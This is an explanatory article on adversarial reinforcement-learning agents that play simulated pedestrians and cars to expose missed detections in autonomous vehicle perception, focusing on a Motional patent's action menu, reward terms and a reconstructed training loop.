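# Training simulated road users by reinforcement learning to make an autonomous vehicle miss them

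## What are missed detections and adversarial driving agents?

An adversarial driving agent is a simulated pedestrian, cyclist or car that a developer trains to make an autonomous vehicle fail. The failures here begin with a missed detection, which means that a road user is missing from the vehicle's list of what is around it. *Learning to identify safety-critical scenarios for an autonomous vehicle* (Fu, Pendleton and colleagues, 2022), a patent owned by the driverless-car company Motional, gives a simple case. An autonomous vehicle steers out to pass a parked car, and its software has already listed a jaywalker nearby. As the vehicle gets closer, the parked car hides the jaywalker, he drops off the list, and then he steps into the road.

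### The perception chain

How the vehicle under test, called the ego vehicle, can miss the jaywalker depends on how it builds its list of objects. It carries several kinds of sensor. Cameras record images. A LiDAR sends out laser light and measures the reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points on surrounding surfaces. Radar does much the same with radio waves. Many times a second, a detector, usually a neural network, processes this data and proposes objects, each with a class (pedestrian, cyclist, car), a box that gives its position and size, and a score for how strongly the data support it. A tracker then links detections over time, so that two successive boxes half a metre apart count as one person walking at a certain speed.

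The steps described so far make up the perception stack, which outputs a list of tracked objects. Forecasting software predicts where each object will go, a planner picks a path and speed that keep clear of those predictions, and the controls turn the plan into steering and braking. *AdvSim*, by Wang, Pun and colleagues, describes detection, forecasting and planning as the usual division in industry, though some newer systems train the three together. In a divided system, the planner works from the list, so the car will not brake for a pedestrian who is missing from it, however good the planner is.

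A road user can drop out at any of the first three links. The sensors may get no return, because LiDAR light can't pass through an object to reach a person behind it, and some objects reflect no radio waves. If the sensor data does contain the person, the detector may still give them a score below its reporting threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a pedestrian who scores 0.4 goes unreported. Developers set a threshold because a detector that reported every faint candidate would make the vehicle brake for nothing. Trackers commonly open a track only after a few detections in a row and close it after a few frames without one, so a person detected only now and then may never get onto the planner's list or may fall off it. However, a tracker that holds a track open for half a second and extrapolates the person's position will keep them on the list through a short gap.

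Two of these links failed together in a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Another car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, which hit her and dragged her. According to Carrier Management's (2024) report on a review of the crash that the engineering consultancy Exponent did for Cruise, much of her body apart from her legs was out of the LiDAR's view once she had fallen. A wide-angle camera on the left side could still capture her feet and lower legs. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software detected the legs briefly but did not classify or track the woman. The robotaxi had already hit her by then, so this failure helps explain the dragging but not the collision.

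### Hidden road users and overlooked ones

Even a perfect detector would miss the jaywalker behind the parked car, because the car blocks the line of sight (occlusion), so this is not strictly a detector failure. If a detector fails to report someone in plain view, better training data or an extra sensor may fix the problem. Occlusion calls for lower speed past parked cars, or for a tracker that keeps the pedestrian on the list for as long as the obstacle could be hiding him.

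A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 seems to have involved an occluded pedestrian. The US transport accident investigator's preliminary account, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), says that a nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue near her school and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV stopped ahead of it. A driverless Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked and struck her; she reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the vehicle detected the child as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and was travelling at under 6 mph on contact. If the company's claims are right, the perception stack detected her about as early as it could have, and the remaining question is whether the vehicle should have been going more slowly. The US road safety regulator's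 *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (NHTSA, 2026) opens an investigation into whether the vehicle showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time.

NHTSA examined crashes of the other kind in its inquiry into Tesla's FSD driving software in reduced visibility. In one group of these crashes, the software "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". Nothing blocks the view of a car directly ahead, though poor visibility does weaken the camera image, so "plain view" is a matter of degree. The regulator's phrase covers two links of the chain, since a vehicle that the software never detected was lost at the sensors or the detector, and one that it lost track of was lost at the tracker.

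Engineers use the word flicker when a road user briefly disappears from the perception output and then returns. The word describes only the output, and the cause may be a parked car blocking the view, a detection score that hovers around the threshold, or a tracker that drops the road user too soon. Fu and colleagues use it both for the jaywalker who passes behind a parked car and for missed perception in general.

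### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software through trial and error. The program that learns is the agent. At each step it receives a description of the situation, the state, and picks an action. The simulator moves the world forward by a fraction of a second and returns a new state together with a number, the reward. A run from the starting situation to some end, such as a collision or a time limit, is an episode. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, here usually a neural network, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely. What counts is the total still to come, and not only the next reward:

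$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten actions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, which is enough for a simulated pedestrian to learn to wait at the kerb for a more dangerous moment to cross.

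*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) describes a small example in which an agent drives a car near the ego vehicle on a simulated four-lane highway, in episodes of about 40 seconds. The agent's state is a table of the positions and velocities of five nearby vehicles. It can move one lane left, move one lane right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. The reward is 1 if only the ego vehicle collides, 0.5 if both cars collide, −1 if only the agent's car does, and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent drives roughly at random and mostly earns nothing. Occasionally a manoeuvre earns a reward of 1, perhaps a lane change that pushes the ego vehicle into a third car, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat that manoeuvre in similar states.

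This training loop doesn't require access to the ego vehicle's code. The driving software is part of the agent's environment, like the road. The agent acts, the ego vehicle responds, and the rewards are enough to train the agent. Testers call this black-box testing. It suits driving software built from neural networks, which nobody can check line by line, but it needs a large number of episodes.

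Developers train adversarial agents because dangerous events are rare. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives the rarity of failures as the reason why sampling scenarios at random is inefficient. *Adaptive stress testing* instead looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. Failures that involve missed detections are even rarer, because two unlikely events have to coincide. If a random pedestrian steps out at a dangerous moment in one run out of a thousand, and the perception stack independently loses a pedestrian at such a moment in one run out of a thousand, both happen together in one run out of a million. A trained agent can steer towards this combination, but only in simulation, because the trial and error consists largely of crashes.

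Developers can also look for misses in recordings of real drives. Motional runs a more powerful perception system offline over its recordings and marks the objects that the vehicle's own software failed to detect. It also searches its logs for road users that the software had trouble with, such as a pedestrian largely hidden by other objects. These are misses by a real detector on real data, which a simulation cannot provide. But the search returns only situations that the fleet has already encountered, and a vehicle that drives sensibly will not have encountered many of the worst ones.

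### Adversaries that cause crashes, and adversaries that cause misses

Agents trained to cause collisions came before agents trained to go undetected. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) trained a lead car to accelerate and brake so that the car behind, controlled by a neural network, would run into it. Over 100,000 episodes they recorded 11,243 collisions, all but 16 of them with one of the two networks they tested. Ten hours of hand-designed driving tests had produced none with either network. The adversary ran for more than 8,000 simulated hours, so the totals exaggerate its advantage over those tests, but it still caused more than two collisions an hour against the weaker network.

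In that experiment, the following car received the correct distance and speed of the car ahead. Wang and colleagues observe that most earlier work on generating dangerous scenarios also tested a planner with access to the true state of everyone in the scene. The highway agents of Srinivasan and colleagues, five years after Kuutti, also receive positions and velocities directly. Such tests can expose a planner that follows too closely or brakes too late, but not a missed detection, because the planner receives the position of a child behind a van just as it would if the child were in the middle of the road. Testing for missed detections requires a simulation in which the vehicle's information can be wrong.

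An adversarial agent can exploit errors in the vehicle's perception in three ways. One is to hide itself. A simulated pedestrian may do this by walking behind a parked car and out again. In the patent by Fu and colleagues, the pedestrian can also choose "missed perception" as an action, alongside walking forward, backward, left or right. Real pedestrians can't choose whether a car's software overlooks them, but when the simulated one picks this *perception-degradation action*, the simulator leaves it out of what the vehicle perceives.

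An agent can also hide another road user while staying in full view itself. For example, a bus that stops beside a crossing can block the view of people stepping off the kerb behind it without ever touching them. In one scenario from Wang and colleagues, the ego vehicle hits a crossing pedestrian after their search program changes the behaviour of a nearby bus. The bus may have blocked the ego vehicle's view, or it may have made the ego vehicle swerve or change speed. An agent that hides others is harder to train than one that hides itself, because it has to line up three road users instead of two.

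The last possibility is a controller that is not a road user and alters what the vehicle's sensors report. Adaptive stress testing often takes this form. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), the controller sets two numbers for each pedestrian's acceleration at each step, and four for the errors that the simulator adds to the vehicle's reading of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The controller represents bad luck in both the pedestrians' movements and the sensors. These errors produce a wrong position rather than a missed detection, although a large enough shift in position may have much the same effect on the planner.

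### Injected misses and sensor-level misses

An injected miss is one that the simulator writes into the perception output. For example, the simulator deletes a pedestrian from the object list for half a second, and the planner receives the shortened list. Each episode takes little compute because no detector runs and the simulator doesn't have to produce camera images or LiDAR points. The tester needs a way to edit the list before it reaches the planner, but doesn't need the planner's code. A simulator that calculates lines of sight and drops hidden road users from the list also injects misses, even though geometry, not the agent, determines which road users are removed.

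A sensor-level miss occurs when a real detector, running on simulated or altered sensor data, fails to detect somebody who is there. Producing one takes far more work. Wang and colleagues start from recorded LiDAR data, remove the points that belong to a vehicle, and fill in the background it was hiding. They then place the vehicle somewhere else, add the points it would return from there, and delete the points it now blocks. They run the complete driving software on the result. If the software misses a pedestrian, the detector or the tracker either had too little data or made a mistake with the data it had.

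The two kinds of miss support different conclusions. Write $m$ for a particular pattern of misses, meaning who disappears, when and for how long, and count "no miss" as one of the patterns. The chance of a collision is then

$$P(\text{collision}) = \sum_m P(m)\, P(\text{collision} \mid m).$$

Injection tests the second factor, how the rest of the vehicle copes once a given miss has occurred, but does not address $P(m)$. Sensor-level simulation addresses both, because the detector has to produce the miss by itself. Even then, the share of an adversary's episodes that contain a miss is not an estimate of $P(m)$ on the road, because training has pushed the agent towards scenes where misses happen.

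If the ego vehicle hits a pedestrian after an injected detection gap of 0.6 seconds, the developer learns that the planner cannot cope with that gap at that distance and speed, but not whether the detector would ever produce one. If the same crash happened in a sensor-level run, the developer could search the log frame by frame for the point where the pedestrian's score fell below the threshold. The developer would still need to know whether the simulated LiDAR points resemble real ones closely enough for that score to be meaningful.

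## How is an agent trained to make a vehicle miss it?

Motional's patent describes training a simulated road user with injected misses. Fu and colleagues filed it in September 2021, and the US patent office granted it in August 2022 as number 11,400,958. The road user may be a pedestrian, a bicycle, a motorcycle or another car. A simulator runs the same scenario repeatedly, and a neural network gradually learns what the road user should do at each moment to end up close to the ego vehicle.

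### One step of the loop

Each step starts from a state, which holds the position, velocity and heading of the ego vehicle and of the agent. On a flat map, this is about ten numbers. The state doesn't include camera images, LiDAR points, or whether the ego vehicle has detected the agent.

The network takes in the state and outputs an action. In one version it is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information forward from earlier inputs, so its action can depend on them. This helps because a single state gives the car's speed but not how that speed has changed. A car that has slowed from 12 to 8 metres per second over the past second is probably reacting to something, perhaps the agent, while a car at a steady 8 probably isn't.

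The agent performs the action, and the ego vehicle's driving software responds by steering, braking or carrying on. The simulator then returns the second state. The agent receives a reward, which is higher if the action brought it closer to the ego vehicle. The training algorithm uses this reward to adjust the network's weights.

The driving software responds, so the simulation is a closed loop in which the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next. Fu and colleagues require this response only in a narrower claim of the patent, so the broadest claim would also cover a simulation in which the ego vehicle follows a fixed path. Testers would learn little from such a simulation, since a car that cannot brake hits pedestrians whether or not it has detected them.

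### The action menu

Each movement the agent can choose has a velocity, so a pedestrian could walk or run. Missed perception is one of several perception-degradation actions. Another misclassifies the agent, for example by labelling a pedestrian as a bicycle. Others alter its perceived position, size or heading.

Any of these errors can mislead a planner. If someone is misclassified as a bicycle, the planner may expect them to move steadily along the road when they are about to stop or turn back. A heading that is wrong by 90 degrees can make a person crossing the road seem to be walking beside it. The broadest claim requires a missed perception, and a separate claim covers misclassification and the other errors. Fu and colleagues also expect the set of actions to grow, because developers can add each new kind of perception failure they discover.

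The agent may combine a movement with a degradation action in the same step. If it had to stand still whenever it went missing, it could not step into the road unseen.

The number of possible combinations is also the main reason to use reinforcement learning here. Suppose a pedestrian walks a fixed route for eight seconds, and the simulator can hide him for one unbroken stretch, measured in tenths of a second. There are only 3,240 such stretches, so running them all would probably be better than training an agent. If he can vanish and reappear at any step, the number of patterns rises to $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$, even with the route still fixed. Fu and colleagues suggest, without reporting a comparison, that their method can scale better than uniform sampling or covering arrays, which are compact sets of tests that include, for example, every pair of parameter values at least once.

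### The agent chooses the miss but does not cause it

The agent decides when a miss happens, but the miss seems to be injected rather than caused by the agent's appearance or movement. The agent can also choose errors in size and heading, which no pedestrian can perform, and its network chooses the error without any sensor data. However, Fu and colleagues' patent at one point describes perception degradation as an action that the perception system has not yet considered, which sounds like a pedestrian whose odd behaviour defeats a real detector.

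Injecting misses takes little computation, which matters most during training. According to *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, a search like this with deep reinforcement learning usually takes many runs, which can require a great deal of computation in a detailed simulator. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who worked at Uber's self-driving unit, explain why such simulation is demanding in *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*. To test a whole vehicle, a simulator would have to produce consistent LiDAR, radar, camera and ultrasonic data, and even then the data would differ from what real sensors record. They proposed simulating the output of perception and forecasting instead, which lets an engineer sketch a scenario out of boxes and paths in minutes.

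Injection also gives the developer an exact record of what was missing from the list, when, and for how long, to compare with what the planner did. But the collisions the agent causes provide no evidence about the detector.

Developers can base the misses on data instead of letting the agent choose them. In the simplest models of this kind that Wong and colleagues studied, the simulator randomly removes road users from the vehicle's detections at the real system's miss rate. If that rate were 10% and every tenth of a second were an independent draw, a particular run of six misses would have a one-in-a-million chance. But a trained agent can pick that run in every episode. Real misses probably fall between these extremes. They tend to cluster, because whatever hid a pedestrian in one frame is usually still there in the next.

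Their more elaborate models come closer to this. One estimates the chance of a miss for each road user from its size and movement. The best, a convolutional neural network trained to imitate a real system's output, also receives the map and a series of images marking the areas the vehicle can't see. *Perception Error Model for Virtual Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* proposes a similar component, also fitted to data, and evaluates it with the open-source driving software Apollo.

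A developer could place such a model between the agent and the planner. The agent would lose its missed-perception action and would have to walk to a place where the model predicts a miss. This seems clearly better than letting the agent choose when to be missed, but the model is likely to be least reliable in the unusual positions that an adversary looks for, because the recordings contain few examples of them.

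The remaining option is to run the real perception software. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) presents SimsV, a tool that looks for weaknesses in Apollo's perception module in a detailed simulator, then uses them to build driving scenarios. These are weaknesses of the module itself, at least on simulated data. The most dangerous scenarios revealed several severe problems in Apollo 7.0. Unlike Motional's scheme, SimsV needs a detailed simulator.

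### The jaywalker and the parked car

Fu and colleagues illustrate the loop with the jaywalker who disappears behind a parked car. They mark two points on the ego vehicle's path around that car as the first and second states. As the vehicle moves from the first point to the second, it stops detecting the jaywalker, who walks towards its path. Whether they collide depends on when he disappears, because the vehicle has fewer ways to avoid him at the nearer point.

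They give no speeds or distances, so these numbers are only an illustration. The ego vehicle travels at 8 metres per second. The jaywalker stands 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side of its path, so they are 20.2 metres apart. The network picks "walk towards the road" together with "missed perception". The simulator moves the jaywalker 15 centimetres and deletes him from the list of objects that the planner receives. The planner receives a parked car with an empty lane beside it, and keeps the vehicle at the same speed. A tenth of a second later the distance is 19.4 metres, and the agent earns a reward for closing it by 0.8 metres.

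Nearly all of that gain comes from the car's own movement, and the agent would have earned almost as much by standing still in full view. The miss increases the reward later, when the car doesn't brake as it would have if its planner had kept the agent on its list. The algorithm therefore has to link the miss to rewards that arrive a second or two afterwards, which it does by learning from the discounted total.

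At first, most of the jaywalker's disappearances have no effect, because he is too far away or reappears while the car still has room to stop. Training gradually favours disappearances just before he steps off the kerb.

The jaywalker can drop off the list either by walking behind the parked car or by choosing the missed-perception action in plain view. Fu and colleagues do not restrict that action to moments when something blocks the view, so the agent has little reason to use the parked car. The resulting crashes would be much less useful, because a planner can slow down next to parked cars in case someone is behind them, but it cannot slow down for every empty stretch of road.

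The basic state covers only the ego vehicle and the agent, so it also leaves out the parked car. The agent can still learn to use the parked car as cover, because the car is in the same place in every run. If the car were parked somewhere else, that training would probably be useless, and the developer would have to start again or add the car's position to the state.

### From a near-collision to a stored test

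If the distance in the second state falls below a threshold, such as one that indicates a collision or near-collision, the system generates a test for the driving software. Fu and colleagues allow the test to draw on the scenario, the first state, the second state or any combination of them.

Developers could use stored tests of this kind routinely. Motional's *Voluntary Safety* (2021) describes scenario tests, in simulation and on closed courses, for situations that the company's engineers have anticipated. For situations that nobody has anticipated, the company relies on supervised driving on public roads. A trained agent could find some of these in simulation, and engineers could then add them to the scenario tests. Motional also runs improved models through simulation before installing them on vehicles, partly to check whether a change has made something else worse. A collection of past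 near-collisions would suit that check well.

However, if a test begins at the second state, the ego vehicle may already be too close to stop, in which case no software could pass. If the test begins earlier, the developer also has to store the agent's behaviour, either as a fixed list of actions or as the trained network.

A fixed list is easy to repeat, but the ego vehicle can pass the test by accident. If a new version of the planner drives slightly more slowly for an unrelated reason, the vehicle may arrive after the jaywalker has crossed and pass without handling missed detections any better. The trained network adjusts to the new timing, so accidental passes of this kind are less likely. But two versions of the software then face different sequences of events, which makes them harder to compare. Storing both the list and the network seems sensible, since the list takes up almost no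 space.

### What the patent leaves open

Fu and colleagues do not name a learning algorithm, and the name of one component, the "value functions engine", gives little indication of which one they use. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state, and some algorithms use these estimates to choose actions. But Fu and colleagues describe the engine as assigning numbers to the connections in a neural network, which sounds more like setting ordinary weights.

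They also fail to separate the network that chooses the agent's actions from the convolutional network that they introduce as part of the ego vehicle's perception system. In some passages, the LSTM operates on the perception network, and training lowers one of that network's weights to discourage the agent from repeating a miss. Another passage gives the aim of the learning as finding out how the ego vehicle should react safely, although the claims describe training the agent. Taken literally, these passages would mean changing the vehicle's perception while the agent is learning to exploit it, so a failure found early in training might no longer exist later. A working system would keep the ego vehicle's software fixed during training and improve it afterwards.

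Two practical details are also missing: how long a miss lasts, and whether the simulator removes the agent before or after the tracker runs. If the simulator deletes the jaywalker from the final list, after the tracker runs, the tracker cannot bridge even a short gap, and the vehicle may fail a test it should have passed.

The patent contains no experiment, and the inventors seem not to have published results for the scheme elsewhere. That isn't unusual, since an applicant can obtain a US patent without having run the invention. The patent shows only that Motional considered the idea worth protecting. Other people's experiments would have to show whether an agent trained this way finds failures that simpler searches overlook. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* describes a fairly similar project, an open-source framework that applies adaptive stress testing in a simple simulator and takes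 its noise disturbances from data.

### A workable version

The following pseudocode is a reconstruction and does not come from the patent. It fills the gaps in the patent's description with REINFORCE, one of the oldest and simplest policy-gradient methods. These methods directly adjust the policy's weights in the direction that raises the expected total reward.

```
RECONSTRUCTION (not from the patent)

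freeze the ego vehicle's driving software
give the agent's network random weights θ

repeat for many batches of episodes:
    for each episode:
        reset the simulator to the parked-car scenario
        until there is a collision or time runs out:
            observe the state, and how long the agent has been missing
            sample a movement and a report (normal, missed, ...)
            detections = all road users in line of sight
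            if report is "missed": delete the agent from detections
            if report is another error: alter the agent's entry
            let the tracker update the object list
            let the planner steer or brake using that list
            advance the simulator by 0.1 s
            record the action and the reward

        if the smallest distance is below the threshold:
            replay the same movements with every report "normal"
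            if the ego vehicle now keeps clear: store the episode as a test

    update θ
```

The update at the end is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t (R_t - b_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

averaged over the episodes in the batch. Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the network gives to the action $a_t$ after everything the agent has observed so far, $h_t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ points in the direction in which the weights would have to change to make that action more likely. $R_t$ is the discounted total reward from step $t$ onwards, $b_t$ is a baseline, such as the average of that total at the same step in other episodes, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If an action led to more reward than usual, its probability goes up, and if it led to less, its probability goes down.

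In the jaywalker example, the car's approach earns the agent most of its reward whatever the agent does. The baseline subtracts the average reward, which removes much of this common part and makes the difference between a well-timed miss and a useless one clearer. The update needs only the agent's own observations, actions and rewards, so the driving software can remain a black box.

Several lines of the pseudocode are additions. The agent observes how long it has been missing because positions and velocities do not reveal this. It needs this information because Fu and colleagues reduce the reward for repeated misses, so the value of another miss depends on earlier ones. The simulator deletes the agent before the tracker runs, so the vehicle has a chance to bridge a short gap. The replay checks whether the misses mattered. If the ego vehicle still hits the jaywalker when every detection is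 correct, the developer has found a planner fault or an unavoidable collision, and should not file it under missed detections.

If an untrained agent chooses among six equally likely reports at each step, it produces six misses in a row only about once in 47,000 attempts, so it may experience too few gaps of 0.6 seconds to learn from them. Developers can avoid this by making each miss last half a second once the agent has chosen it. This speeds up early training, but shorter gaps are never tested.

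## What is the agent rewarded for?

Training pushes the agent towards whatever brings the highest total reward, so a simulated jaywalker will learn to exploit missed detections only if doing so increases that reward. Fu and colleagues describe five things that can raise or lower it. The broadest claim of their patent requires only one, getting closer to the ego vehicle, and narrower claims add the other four. The patent describes all five in words, so each formula here is one possible reading.

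### Getting closer to the vehicle

Write $d_t$ for the distance between the agent and the ego vehicle at step $t$. The simplest reading is that the agent earns the number of metres by which the gap shrinks:

$$r^{\text{close}}_t = d_t - d_{t+1}.$$

Claims 1 and 10 compare the distances before and after an action differently. In claim 1 the reward is greater when the later distance "meets" the earlier one, while in claim 10 it is greater when the later distance is less. If "meets" means "equals", the agent in claim 1 would do best by keeping the distance unchanged, which can't be the intention. Elsewhere in the patent, an action earns a reward if it brings the vehicle closer to a collision, which agrees with claim 10.

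Neither claim requires the reward to grow with the distance closed. A developer could give 1 for every step that shrinks the gap and −1 for every step that doesn't, but then the agent would earn more by approaching in many small steps. With the formula above, the number of steps makes no difference. Suppose the distances at one-second intervals are 30, 22, 15, 9 and 4 metres. The agent earns

$$8 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 26 = 30 - 4.$$

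Each distance in between enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the starting and final distances remain. (A discount factor below 1 spoils the exact cancellation and makes it slightly better to close the gap early.)

This sum does not depend on whether the ego vehicle detected the agent. An agent that goes through the same distances in full view also earns 26, and one that runs into the car in full view earns 30. So this term rewards closeness, and a miss helps only if it lets the agent get closer than it could while visible. If the ego vehicle brakes in time for every pedestrian it detects, the agent needs a miss to get close, and training will favour misses. If the planner brakes too late even for detected pedestrians, the agent can get close without a miss by stepping in front of the car.

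Chen, Yurtsever and colleagues (2023), in *Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling*, trained a simulated pedestrian with a reward of this general kind. Every 0.05 seconds, the pedestrian chose a change of direction. It earned $10/(1+d)$ for moving closer to the car, lost that amount plus 1 for moving away, and received a separate collision reward that grew with the change in its momentum. The car reacted to the pedestrian's true position, so the pedestrian could not go undetected. The car braked once the pedestrian was in the road and within 10 metres. After training, the pedestrian still caused a head-on collision by turning in the last few steps and walking straight at the car.

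Fu and colleagues give no separate reward for a collision. When the agent starts 30 metres away, a near miss at half a metre earns 29.5 and a crash earns 30. This may not matter much to Motional, because its system also stores near-collisions as tests. *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique* (Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot, 2020) instead gives 0.25 for a collision, and between −0.01 and 0.01 each for closeness and for time spent at an unsafe distance, so any crash outranks any near miss. It leaves out sensor uncertainty, so its agent can't earn anything from a missed detection either.

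An agent rewarded for closing the gap to the car loses reward as the gap grows again after the car passes. If the gap is 30 metres at both the start and the end of the run, these rewards sum to zero, however close the two came. To avoid this, the developer can end the run when the gap starts to grow, or reward the agent for the smallest distance it reached.

### Beating the record

Fu and colleagues do something like the latter. Their system keeps the lowest distance recorded in earlier runs of the same scenario, here $d^*$, and increases the reward when the agent gets closer than that:

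$$r^{\text{rec}}_t = \begin{cases} B & \text{if } d_{t+1} < d^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When this happens, every earlier action in the run also earns a bonus, $C$. In the example, the final distance of 4 metres beats an earlier record of 6 metres, so the agent's first three actions each earn $C$.

An agent that can already get within 6 metres might otherwise stop looking for ways to get closer. The bonus for earlier actions rewards preparation, such as walking behind the parked car three seconds before stepping out. The discounted total already rewards preparation to some extent, because with a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a bonus three seconds away still counts for 74% of its value. Adding $C$ to every earlier action also gives longer approaches more bonuses, so the agent may learn to prolong its approach.

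The record also makes the reward unstable. Once a run has ended in a crash, the record is zero and no later run can beat it. If that crash happened by chance early in training, the bonus disappears before the agent has learned to repeat it. Because the network doesn't receive the record as an input, the same action in the same state can also earn a bonus in one run but not in the next. Resetting the record periodically would help with the first problem, and giving the network the record would help with the second.

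### Doing something new

An agent that has found one way to cause a crash tends to repeat it. Fu and colleagues therefore compare its action with the one it took in the same state in an earlier run, and give a higher reward the more the two differ:

$$r^{\text{new}}_t = w\, D(a_t, a'_t).$$

Here $a'_t$ is the earlier action, $D$ measures how much the two actions differ, and $w$ is a weight. The paper doesn't define $D$, so it is unclear, for example, whether going missing while walking left differs more from walking left in full view or from going missing while walking right.

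Under the patent's claims, an agent earns more reward for an action that differs from earlier ones, even if nothing dangerous follows. If this reward is weighted heavily enough, a simulated pedestrian could collect it by moving about on the pavement in a new way each time. However, one passage in the description compares sets of actions with "other solutions found for the same driving scenario", which suggests that only successful runs should count.

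*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* restricts the reward in this way, so a run earns something for novelty only if it ends in a failure. The method cuts each path into $n$ pieces, finds the centre $c^i$ of each piece, and averages the distances between matching centres:

$$D(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert c_1^i - c_2^i \rVert.$$

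The reward is proportional to the average of this measure over the best failures found so far. That seems better than the patent's version, but the measure compares only positions. Suppose a pedestrian walks the same route in two runs and vanishes from the object list when the car is 20 metres away in one and 8 metres away in the other. The measure would treat the two crashes as almost identical, although the planner has far more options at 20 metres. For missed detections, it would also have to compare when the agent became undetected and for how long.

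### Moving towards cover

Since the jaywalker can choose to go missing in plain view, he has little reason to use the parked car. Fu and colleagues give him one by rewarding him for approaching an "occlusion point":

$$r^{\text{cover}}_t = o_t - o_{t+1},$$

where $o_t$ is his distance from that point. They don't say exactly where it lies. A sensible choice would be the edge of the parked car, past which the ego vehicle can't see. The matching claim measures the distance to an "object or pedestrian" instead, which would also cover an agent that walks towards another road user.

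The reward for being near cover is the only one of the five terms tied to a physical cause of missed detections. But a person can be near cover without being hidden. Someone standing on the road side of the parked car is as close to its edge as someone crouching behind it. The simulator could instead calculate the line of sight and reward the agent for each step it spends out of the vehicle's view.

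These rewards cancel in the same way as the closing rewards. If the jaywalker starts 6 metres from the edge of the parked car, walks to within 1 metre of it, and then steps out until he is 3 metres away, he earns 5 and loses 2. If this term has a large weight, he may earn the most by staying behind the parked car, where he endangers no one. The developer could stop counting the term once the jaywalker has reached cover.

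### Charging for repeated misses

Without a cost, the jaywalker could be missing from start to finish. Fu and colleagues reduce the reward for a perception-degradation action each time the agent performs one. If $n_t$ is the number of such actions it has already taken in the run, one version is

$$r^{\text{repeat}}_t = \begin{cases} -c\,n_t & \text{if the agent degrades perception again} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

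The agent receives no penalty for the first miss, a penalty of $c$ for the second and $2c$ for the third. This encourages it to save its misses for when they make a difference.

The developer could also halve a step's reward for each earlier miss, which is perhaps closer to the patent's wording. But closing rewards can be negative, and halving a negative reward shrinks the loss. An agent moving away from the car would then benefit from a miss, so subtracting a penalty is safer.

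Both versions count misses regardless of their spacing. At ten steps a second, a continuous gap of 0.6 seconds contains six misses and incurs a penalty of $15c$. Six separate one-step misses incur the same penalty, even though a tracker can easily bridge each one and real misses tend to cluster. A fixed penalty for each new gap, plus a smaller one for each step it lasts, would fit real detectors better. The penalty also ignores conditions, so a miss in good light at 5 metres counts as much as one in heavy rain at 60 metres, although a real detector is much less likely to make the first.

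### The full calculation

The same approach from 30 to 4 metres shows how the terms interact. Suppose the earlier record is 6 metres and the vehicle misses the agent in the second and fourth steps. The invented weights are $B = 10$ for beating the record, $C = 2$ for each earlier action, and $c = 3$ for the second miss. This example leaves out the terms for novelty and cover.

| Distance | Report | Closing | Record | Repeat | Total |
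|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 → 22 m | normal | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 22 → 15 m | missed | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 15 → 9 m | normal | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 9 → 4 m | missed | 5 | 10 | −3 | 12 |
| Whole run | | 26 | 16 | −3 | 39 |

An agent that went through the same distances in full view would earn 42, because it would avoid the penalty for the second miss. If the ego vehicle is as bad at avoiding visible pedestrians as hidden ones, an agent trained on this reward learns to stay visible.

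Suppose the ego vehicle does brake for visible pedestrians. Without the second miss, it slows down in the last second and the final distance is 7 metres instead of 4. The closing rewards then sum to 23 and the record stands, so the run earns 23 in total. The second miss raises the total to 39, so training will favour it.

All of that difference comes from the invented record bonuses. Without them, the second miss would gain the agent 3 metres and lose it 3 points, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either course. The patent doesn't give any weights, and badly chosen ones could produce an agent that never uses its missed-perception action.

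### Rewarding likely failures

Adaptive stress testing charges for misses according to how unlikely they are. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. At each step, their agent chooses a disturbance $x$, and a probability model gives the density $p(x \mid s)$ of that disturbance in state $s$. The reward is

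$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every step before the end.} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from a failure, and $R_E$ is a nonnegative constant. Testers generally set $R_E$ to 0, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020).

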